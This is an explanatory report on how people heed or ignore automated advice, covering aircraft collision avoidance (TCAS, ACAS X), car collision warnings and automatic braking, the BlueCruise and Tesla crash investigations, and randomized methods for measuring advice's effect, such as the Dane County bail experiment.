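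Crews were less likely to respond when the instruction reversed their current path, such as when a descending aircraft had to climb. Excluding parallel approaches, 47% responded to a reversal, compared with about 68% for other instructions (calculated from the published figures). Part of this gap comes from how the test defined a response, because an aircraft already climbing at 400 feet per minute counts as responding to a climb instruction even if the pilot does nothing. But a reversal is also harder for the pilot, who has to abandon one plan and carry out another within seconds.

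### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' onboard collision avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his order, while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

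The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb. But the controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart, had already ordered the crew to descend, and they had no time to find out which instruction was right. The controller did not know which advisories TCAS had issued to either crew. His order could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but TCAS had already instructed its crew to descend.

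The pilots had to choose between two authorities, and the rules of the time were unclear about which took priority, so this was not simply a case of pilots distrusting a machine. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the advisory.

The clearer rule has not stopped every crew from following a controller instead of TCAS. In June 2011, a controller's error put a Germanwings Airbus and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths over Switzerland. The jet's crew followed the controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and about 1.1 kilometres horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and investigators found no explanation for their decision.

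*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), advises controllers to stop giving instructions once a pilot reports an advisory. This only works if the pilot has time to report it, and the Tupolev's crew did not report theirs.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot carry out the instruction. A traffic alert arms the function, and a resolution advisory activates it. The autopilot then brings the aircraft to a safe vertical speed and, once the threat has passed, steers it back towards its assigned altitude. The pilot can instead switch off the autopilot and follow guidance on the display, or use the ordinary manual procedure.

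The function makes compliance the default, so the aircraft follows the advisory even if a startled pilot does nothing, and a pilot has to intervene to refuse it. It should help most with late, weak and excessive responses, which are more common than refusals. Car makers have gone further with automatic braking, which does not require the driver's agreement.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of advisories, based on more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. If these flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as frequent as in Europe, there would have been about 140 advisories in total. Most crews therefore seem to accept the function, but it is unclear from this figure how many would have followed the advisory by hand. Airbus also found that the function was active on only just over 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft in service,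 though all newly built aircraft had it.

### Preventing needless advisories

A second Airbus function reduces unnecessary instructions to level off. TCAS projects an aircraft's current path forward and does not account for the autopilot's upcoming level-off, so it may warn of a collision with an aircraft 1,000 feet above the altitude where the climb will end. If a traffic alert sounds when the aircraft is close to its assigned altitude, the function makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent earlier, which usually removes the need for an advisory.

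Pilots can do the same by hand, and IFATCA recommends that they slow to 1,500 feet per minute or less for the last 1,000 feet. With an automatic function, they don't have to remember to do it.

Fewer needless advisories should give crews more reason to take the remaining ones seriously. But as with the Kenyan alerts, preventing the advisories that pilots follow most often could make compliance look worse. If the function had prevented every instruction to level off in the European data, the share of correct responses would have dropped from 55% to 31%, even if no pilot had behaved differently.

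### Advice that allows for the pilot's response

ACAS X is a family of newer systems whose designers accounted for uncertainty about what the pilot will do when choosing the advice. The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, is meant to succeed TCAS. The designers used a computer to calculate the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations, instead of writing rules for each one. The aircraft looks up the results in a table.

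An early version of the method appears in Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. They gave a near-collision a cost of 1 and each new advisory a cost of 0.01. Ignoring later changes, an advisory is therefore worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. The computer worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet:

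J(k, s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J(k − 1, s′, a′)

Here J is the expected cost of giving advice a in situation s with k seconds left, and C is the immediate cost of that advice. T is the probability that the situation then becomes s′, and "min" means that the system will choose the best advice again a second later. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for an instruction to descend, 0.046 for waiting and 0.055 for an instruction to climb, so the system issued the instruction to descend.

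The pilot enters through T. TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead assumed a one-in-six chance of a response at each second, starting when the advisory appears, which gives the same average delay. The probability that the pilot has still not responded n seconds later is:

(5/6)ⁿ⁺¹

This is about 33% after five seconds and 13% after ten. A system designed on the assumption that every pilot responds after exactly five seconds can delay its advisory until that leaves just enough time to avoid a collision. Allowing for pilots who take ten seconds is a reason to warn earlier, though this has to be weighed against issuing more needless advisories.

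The best time to change an instruction also depends on what the pilot is likely to do. Suppose a pilot is descending on the system's instruction, but climbing now looks safer. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared two assumptions about how the pilot would react to a new instruction. Under both, the pilot had a one-in-four chance of responding to it each second. Under the first, a pilot who did not respond at once stopped following any advice, while under the second, the pilot might keep descending.

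Under the second assumption, the system reversed its advice in a wider range of situations, to give the pilot more time to change direction. It also sometimes told the pilot to descend faster. In the situations compared, this was never worthwhile under the first assumption, because changing the instruction was too likely to make the pilot stop descending.

The system cannot directly detect whether the pilot is complying, so it estimates this every second from the aircraft's vertical speed. A pilot who responds weakly may therefore get different advice than a pilot who responds fully.

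The likelihood of a response can even change which direction is best. If R is the probability that the crew responds, then:

risk = R × risk if the crew responds + (1 − R) × risk if it does not

Suppose an aircraft is climbing and has a 10% risk of a near-collision if the crew ignores the advisory. Following an instruction to descend would lower the risk to 1%, and following an instruction to climb faster would lower it to 2%. The instruction to descend would be better if every crew complied. But if 50% of crews would follow the instruction to descend and 70% would follow the instruction to climb faster, the overall risks are 5.5% and 4.4%, so the instruction to climb faster is better.

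Londner and Moss make the same point, and they tested how much it matters in nearly four million simulated encounters. TCAS looked safer when they used an average response rate for every instruction to climb or descend than when they used a separate rate for each encounter. The average overestimated compliance in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

ACAS Xa's advice is the best available only according to the penalties its developers chose and the way they assumed pilots and aircraft would behave. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how the developers repeatedly changed those penalties after seeing how the system performed in simulations.

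The same paper cites a simulation study in which ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories and 47% safer when one of the two crews did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories. But in the paper's own simulations, the risk depended far more on whether pilots responded than on which system they used.

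## Collision warnings and automatic braking in cars

A driver about to hit the car in front may get a warning only two or three seconds before impact, while an airline pilot gets a collision avoidance instruction at least 15 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

Forward collision warning uses radar, a camera or both to track vehicles ahead. It sounds a chime and shows a warning on the dashboard when a collision seems likely. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently. Only the warning is advisory, because it leaves the action to the driver.

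We can't count ignored warnings by comparing crashes in cars that only warn with crashes in cars that also brake, largely because a driver can obey a warning immediately and still crash.

### Why an obedient driver can be too late

After the warning sounds, the driver has to notice it, look at the road, work out what is wrong and press the brake. The car travels at full speed during all of this, and then it needs more distance to stop. If the vehicle ahead is stationary:

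stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph, which is 88 feet per second, and the warning sounds 220 feet before a stopped car, or 2.5 seconds before impact. The driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes about as hard as a modern car can on a dry road, losing 32 feet per second of speed every second. The car needs:

88 × 1.5 + 88² / (2 × 32) = 132 + 121 = 253 feet

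That is 33 feet too many. When the driver starts braking, 88 feet of road remain, so the speed at impact is:

√(88² − 2 × 32 × 88) ≈ 46 feet per second, or about 31 mph

If the driver takes 2 seconds to react, the impact is at about 48 mph. Both reaction times come from a driving simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Drivers who had looked away from the road for less than 1.1 seconds responded to a hazard in 1.5 seconds on average. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often.

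Automatic braking avoids most of this delay. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force, as the NTSB assumes in its calculations, the car in the example needs about 139 feet to stop. Automatic braking could therefore start 1.6 seconds before impact, nearly a second after the warning, and still prevent a crash that a driver who heeded the warning could not.

Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the shortest warning that allows the driver to stop in time:

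minimum warning = reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration)

| Speed | Reacts in 1.5 seconds, brakes hard | Reacts in 2 seconds, brakes hard | Reacts in 2 seconds, brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 2.2 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| 60 mph | 2.9 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 75 mph | 3.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

A late warning can still help, because drivers can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. But a fast driver who brakes moderately needs more than five seconds to stop, and the car's sensors may not recognise the danger that early.

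Earlier warnings would give drivers more time but also produce more needless alerts. Ford told the NTSB that at long range its sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object, such as a road sign or a bridge. Earlier warnings would also go to more drivers who had already seen the car ahead and were about to brake. The surgical alerts for low blood pressure involve the same trade-off.

Braking unnecessarily is more dangerous than sounding an unnecessary warning because the car behind may not stop in time. Ford's system therefore requires more certainty to brake than to warn. At speeds above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, does not slow down for objects that its sensors have never detected moving. The owner's manual does not mention this limit.

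### Crash reductions with and without braking

The best-known comparison is Jessica Cicchino's *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. It used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014 to compare crash rates per insured vehicle between cars with these systems and the same models without them.

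Cicchino found that warnings alone reduced the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front by 27%, and warnings with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. A system that braked at speeds up to 19 mph without first warning the driver reduced it by 43%, more than warnings alone did, even though it gave the driver no advice. Many rear-end crashes happen in slow traffic, which probably helps explain why the low-speed system prevented so many.

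These estimates depend on which cars are in the data. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) put the reduction in rear-end crashes from automatic braking at about 40%. The figure rose to 50% after Cicchino added another carmaker and another year of crashes from some states.

Newer figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers and crash reports from 16 states. In the study, cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

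A second report, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), covers injuries and systems that help drivers stay in their lane. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane, and lane keeping assistance also steers the car back.

| System | Reduction in all relevant crashes | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
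| Collision warning alone (Cicchino) | 27% | 20% |
| Low-speed braking without a warning (Cicchino) | 43% | 45% |
| Collision warning and automatic braking (Cicchino) | 50% | 56% |
| Collision warning and automatic braking (PARTS) | 49% | 55% |
| Lane departure warning alone (PARTS) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance (PARTS) | 5% | 9% |

The relevant crashes are front-to-rear collisions in the first four rows and crashes in which a single vehicle left the road in the last two. PARTS's injury figures cover only moderate or worse injuries, while Cicchino's cover any injury.

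PARTS had no count of how far each car had been driven, so it relied on a method called quasi-induced exposure. This compares crashes that the system might prevent with "control" crashes that it should not affect:

reduction = 1 − (relevant crashes / control crashes, with the system) / (relevant crashes / control crashes, without it)

If cars with automatic braking had 50 relevant crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars without it had 100, the reduction would be 50%. Drivers who spend less time on the road should have fewer crashes of both kinds, so they would not distort the result much. However, drivers who are especially careful about the car in front could still distort it.

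PARTS did not estimate the effect of collision warnings alone, because few of the newer models had warnings without automatic braking. Cicchino's comparison of the two is therefore based on cars that are now more than ten years old.

### Why the gap does not count ignored warnings

By Cicchino's figures, a group of cars that would have 100 rear-end crashes with neither system would have 73 with warnings alone and 50 with warnings and automatic braking. The difference of 23 crashes doesn't necessarily mean that drivers ignored the warnings in those cases.

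But automatic braking also prevents crashes when the driver responds too late, brakes too gently, or gets no warning. The driver in the earlier example reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked as hard as possible, but could not prevent a crash that automatic braking would have prevented. The same could be true of all 23 drivers.

The 23 crashes could also leave out many ignored warnings. In some of the 50 crashes that still happened, the driver may have ignored a warning and the automatic braking may have come too late. The gap of 23 is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of ignored warnings.

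The comparison has other problems. Cicchino compared each system with the same car models without it, so the 27% and 50% come from separate comparisons. The cars with automatic braking may have had better sensors or different kinds of drivers than the cars with only warnings. People who pay extra for a safety system may be more careful than other drivers, which would make both systems look better than they are. If automatic braking turns a serious crash into a small bump that nobody reports to the police, it will appear in the statistics as a prevented crash.

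The 27% figure is closer to a causal effect than to a compliance rate, which would also count drivers who braked after a warning but had already seen the danger. A low figure could mean that drivers ignored the warnings, that the warnings came too late, or that most drivers did not need them.

Some of the remaining crashes happen because the sensors miss the danger. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that systems with warnings and automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41%, and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%. Drivers are probably no less willing to brake for a truck than for a car, so poorer detection is the more plausible explanation.

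### Ignoring a warning and switching it off

A collision warning can fail to prevent a crash because the driver hears it and keeps going, or because the driver found the chimes annoying and had already switched them off in a settings menu. Urgency can explain the first case, since the driver has only a second or two to respond and may not be making a choice at all. It can hardly explain the second, because the driver may have had plenty of time to think about it.

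Crash statistics often combine the two. PARTS knows which systems each car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. If the drivers who switch a system off have about the same risk of crashing as everyone else, then:

measured reduction = share of cars with the system on × reduction when it is on

If a lane warning prevents 10% of road-departure crashes when it is on, and half of drivers have switched it off, the measured reduction is 5%. This may partly explain why lane departure warnings alone showed no significant benefit. Another possible reason is that some drivers who leave the road are asleep or drunk and cannot respond well to a warning. A system that steers the car back still helps these drivers, unless they have switched it off too.

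Carmakers can make a system harder to switch off. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, according to the NTSB, drivers cannot turn off the forward collision warning. They can turn off automatic braking, but it comes back on the next time they start the car, so drivers who dislike it have to turn it off on every trip, and those who forget are still protected.

Needless warnings give drivers a reason to switch a system off and may also make them pay less attention to the warnings they leave on. Even accurate warnings can be very frequent. NTSB cites a study by Mueller and colleagues of everyday driving in cars that partly drove themselves but required hands on the wheel. On average, drivers got a first warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph.

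Unlike most hospital alerts, these warnings were usually accurate, since the driver's hands probably were off the wheel. But almost none came just before a crash. A driver could easily learn to touch the wheel for a moment, which stops the warning even if the driver isn't watching the road.

### When the car does most of the driving

Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways.

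These systems give drivers two kinds of urgent message. An attention warning tells a driver who is looking away to watch the road, while a takeover request tells the driver to take control because the car cannot continue safely. The system can make a takeover request only if it detects the problem. If it fails to detect a stopped car, it will keep driving towards that car without warning the driver.

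Drivers who supervise such a system have less reason to expect trouble, which makes trouble harder to see. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of roads. When half of the clips contained a hazard, younger people needed about a quarter of a second of viewing to answer correctly 80% of the time, and older people needed just under half a second. In another study, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw them briefly missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. Dangerous situations on a quiet highway are far rarer than 1 in 100.

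Even a driver who sees a hazard may wait for the car to respond. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues in which drivers noticed an upcoming hazard but expected the automated system to handle it. Waiting is more dangerous when time is short, because a driver who takes two seconds to see whether the car will brake may then be unable to stop in time.

Several studies that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers were more likely to do other things while using partial automation than while driving themselves. In a survey of owners of three brands, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by brand. A system's design and advertising may both affect how closely people supervise it.

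It is also unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer. An IIHS study that the NTSB cites compared certain Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. Both groups had crash avoidance systems. After adjustment for other factors, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates.

### The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using the hands-free driving system BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither its driver nor the car itself braked or steered before the impact.

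A camera on the steering column monitored where the driver was looking. The car warned him to watch the road twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, each warning meant he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds.

The recordings show that the driver's response to the two urgent warnings was more complicated than ignoring them. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the central display. He had told police that he was looking for directions to a charging station. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning but was too short for him to see that the Honda was stationary.

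The driver had time to stop after the second warning, which sounded when his car was about 880 feet from the Honda, or 8 seconds away at 75 mph. Someone who took 2 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed only 3.7 of those 8 seconds. The road was straight enough for him to have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, away, and another driver had just avoided it by changing lanes.

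But those warnings were about his eyes. The car never warned him about the stopped vehicle ahead, so he did not reject a correct collision warning. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation. This is also reliance in Meyer's sense, since he took too few precautions while the collision warning was silent.

### The BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia

Eight days later, another Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit two stopped cars on a highway in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The Ford was going about 72 mph through roadworks where the limit was 45. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08.

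Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car had warned the driver to watch the road. The monitor recorded her as looking ahead for the last 5 seconds, but a picture from 2 seconds before the crash shows her holding an object that looks like a phone, probably at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators sat another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there, the monitor recorded him as watching the road every time.

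The car's sensors detected the stopped vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. The software called for a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 20 feet away, which was too late for even a sober driver to respond. It is not known whether the warning reached the driver.

The driver's speed also reduced the time she had to react. Because of a curve in the road, drivers could see the stopped cars from about 524 feet away. She had 5 seconds at 71 mph, and would have had nearly 8 at 45 mph. Another car swerved out of the way just ahead of her and may have blocked her view for part of that time. The NTSB concluded that at the speed limit, an attentive driver would probably have been able to start avoiding the stopped cars, and the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

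Ford responded that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor, ArcaMax reported. Ford was right that no equipment failed, and the NTSB considered both crashes likely to be beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. The NTSB criticized Ford for letting people use hands-free driving in those conditions with a driver monitor whose requirements were easy to meet.

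NHTSA upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, partly to study drivers' ability to respond. By then, it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving these cars and similar Ford vehicles. The two fatal crashes illustrate how supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Investigations of Tesla

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Tesla. The driver in a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, but the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The driver in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on his phone. In every earlier crash with partial automation that it investigated, the NTSB found that inattention from relying too much on the system was part of the probable cause.

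The Williston figure also shows why steering wheel sensors are a poor test of attention. They can detect a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver is looking at the road, and a driver who is watching carefully may barely touch the wheel. Ford's camera is an improvement, but both BlueCruise crashes show that it can also misjudge whether a driver is paying attention.

*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating other Tesla crashes, in fog and similar conditions, in which the self-driving software did not warn drivers that they needed to take over. The agency has raised this investigation to a level that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. If the car gives no alert, the driver's failure to take over cannot show how people respond to alerts.

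Condon also describes a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside it. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without the car's data, people could easily have mistaken this for a failure of the automation.

No federal rule requires cars to record what their automation was doing, so such data is often missing. US carmakers must report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of partial automation being in use. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had each submitted fewer than ten. The NTSB suspects that much of this difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars often notify the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an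 online forum nearly two weeks later. The reports therefore can't be used to determine which company's drivers are worst at responding to warnings.

### Rules on braking and driver monitoring

US regulators have focused mostly on making cars brake better. In 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that will require collision warnings and automatic braking on new passenger cars. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes will have to activate, but the standard sets no minimum for how much they must slow the car.

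Braking can save lives even when it cannot prevent a crash. A car going 62 mph needs 146 feet to stop. NTSB calculated that a car going 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

The standard was due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying this until September 2031. The delay is not final, because the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's official publication, although NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. NHTSA says that in early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. It is also asking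 for evidence about the risks of unnecessary braking.

The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

American cars would still have automatic braking despite the delay. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have kept a voluntary promise to put it on nearly all new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is about how well it must work, especially in the dark and at speeds like those in the two BlueCruise crashes.

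The United States has no performance standard for monitoring drivers. In March, NTSB (2026) called for better monitoring systems that can detect distraction. It wants them to add up short glances away from the road and to distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone in the same direction. Congress had required a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving by November 2024, but NHTSA missed that deadline. According to NTSB, the agency expected to finish analysing public comments by November 2026 and had given no date for a proposed rule.

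The European Union already requires automatic braking on new cars, and it has gone further than the United States on monitoring drivers. Since 2024, new models have needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, and since July 2026 all new cars have needed one. The requirement applies whether the person or the car is doing most of the driving.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, sets stricter tests for its top ratings. Cars must warn drivers who look away for more than 3 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver watches the road for 2 seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, and none of his final glances at the road would have been long enough to reset the count.

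## How to measure what advice changes

Researchers can measure what advice changes by hiding it in randomly chosen cases and comparing what people do with and without it. Crash statistics, hospital override logs and radar records of pilots cannot show what people would have done without the advice.

### The same case with and without advice

For each case i, let Dᵢ(1) be 1 if the person acts when the advice is shown and 0 if not. Let Dᵢ(0) be 1 if the same person would act in the same case with the advice hidden, and 0 if not. The causal effect of the advice is the average difference over n cases:

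effect = (1/n) × Σ [Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0)]

Nobody can observe both the decision a person made with advice and the decision they would have made in the same case without it. A dispatcher who has seen an alert cannot take the same call again without knowing about it, and if someone asks her what she would have done otherwise, her honest answer may be wrong.

If a computer shows the advice in a random half of cases, researchers can estimate its average effect. The two halves should be about equally difficult, urgent and well staffed, so the share of people who act when the advice is hidden estimates the share who would have acted without it in the other half. The suppressed alerts in Copenhagen worked this way. Researchers still cannot tell whether the advice changed any particular decision.

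### Agreement and influence

Suppose an AI advises people to act in 1,000 urgent cases. In 900, the person would have acted anyway. In 60, the person acts because of the advice, and in the other 40, the person does not act with or without it.

agreement = 960 / 1,000 = 96%

effect = 96% − 90% = 6 percentage points

share of the possible gain = 60 / 100 = 60%

The 96% greatly overstates the AI's influence, while the 6 points understate it, because the AI persuaded most of the people it could have persuaded. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call the 60% a forward persuasion rate. Their backward rate is the share of the people who acted who did so because of the message, here 60 / 960, or about 6%. The forward rate is the better measure of whether people disregard advice, because it excludes those who would have acted without it.

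If researchers hid the advice in half of the 1,000 cases, they would expect about 480 of the 500 people who saw it to act, and about 450 of the 500 who didn't. The estimated effect would be 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

The 60% figure also depends on the assumption that the advice discourages nobody from acting, which Jun and Lee call "no backlash". If 10 people who would have acted anyway refused because a machine told them to act, the same total would mean that the AI had persuaded 70 others, and the true forward rate would be 70%. Without this assumption, the calculated rate is only a minimum.

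Low agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose software flags 1,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are dangerous, and doctors override the alerts on the 900 safe ones. They change all 100 dangerous prescriptions, but would have caught only 40 without the alerts. Agreement is only 10%, but the effect is again 6 points, because the alerts prevent all 60 dangerous prescriptions that the doctors would have missed, though they also interrupt the doctors needlessly 900 times.

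Something like this may happen in real hospitals. Clinicians override most drug alerts, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking decision support to reductions of up to 81% in medication errors among inpatients. The 81% figure may not come from hospitals with high override rates.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, developed a way to test both whether advice changes decisions and whether it improves them. They applied it to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond (a promise to return to court).

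The Public Safety Assessment scores an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, based on age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise.

The table uses counts for 1,891 cases from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

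| Judge's decision | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the advice was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the advice was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Agreed with the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The advice made cash bail more common in some cases and less common in others. These changes cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed, which could wrongly suggest that the judge ignored the advice. When a system can recommend either action, researchers therefore need to measure its effect on agreement. Here the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. It removed about a fifth of the disagreement, compared with 58% in the trial of Swedish ambulance dispatchers.

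To find out whether these changes were improvements, Imai and colleagues divided cases into three kinds. In a safe case, the person would commit no new crime whatever the judge decided. In a preventable case, the person would commit one only if released, and in a risky case, they would do so either way. Good advice should lead to more detention in preventable cases and less in safe ones.

Nobody can tell for certain which kind a case is. If someone commits a crime after release, for example, the case could be preventable or risky. But if detention never causes crime, and the advice affects crime only through the judge's decision, then:

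rise in detention in preventable cases = fall in crime / share of cases that are preventable

If showing the advice lowered the crime rate by 1 percentage point and 5% of cases were preventable, the judge must have detained 20 more of every 100 people in preventable cases. To estimate the share of preventable cases, Imai and colleagues had to assume that their data included everything relevant the judge knew. This is doubtful, because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family. They checked what would happen if the assumption were wrong, and the results changed little.

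In the early data, the advice had little overall effect on decisions in any of the three kinds of case. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of risk, and stricter towards higher-risk men. It seemed to widen the gap between how the judge treated men and women, but had no clear effect on racial differences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare error rates without assuming that they knew everything the judge knew. The difficulty is that when a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond, so nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions. But random assignment makes the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond about equal in both groups. If more of them get one in one group, fewer of them must be getting unnecessary bail. So:

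change in error rate = change in (signature bond, then a new crime) − change in (signature bond, no new crime)

In Imai and colleagues' early counts, the share of all cases with a signature bond and a new crime fell from 22.38% to 21.31% when the judge saw the advice, while the share with a signature bond and no new crime rose from 52.39% to 53.06%. The error rate therefore fell by 1.07 + 0.67 = 1.74 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using updated data and a more precise method, also found no significant improvement. They found that automatically following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions.

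The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that decisions moved modestly towards the advice. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the advice was available and 58% when it was not. But the rate of new crimes did not change significantly (28% of all cases with the advice and 27% without it), and neither did the other outcomes.

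Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, and that bail did little to deter anyone. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect advice that the judge always followed could not have helped much. Lawyers for both sides also saw the printout, so some of its effect on decisions may have come through their arguments.

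### The people whom advice moves

Researchers can also use random display to test whether acting helped the patients whose treatment changed because of the advice. Random display serves as an "instrument", something that changes decisions but is unrelated to how sick the patients are.

In the example of 1,000 urgent cases, suppose 5.0% of patients die when the advice is hidden and 4.4% when it is shown. Then:

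effect of acting = (4.4% − 5.0%) / (96% − 90%) = −10 percentage points

Treatment saved about one in ten of the patients for whom the advice changed the doctor's decision. The effect may be different for the 90% of patients who would have been treated anyway, and for those whose doctors would not have treated them with or without the advice.

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) uses this method. A government had randomised the use of a system's recommendations, and the assignment strongly predicted whether people complied. In cases where the assignment led people to comply, complying reduced unmet demand for medicines by an estimated 37%.

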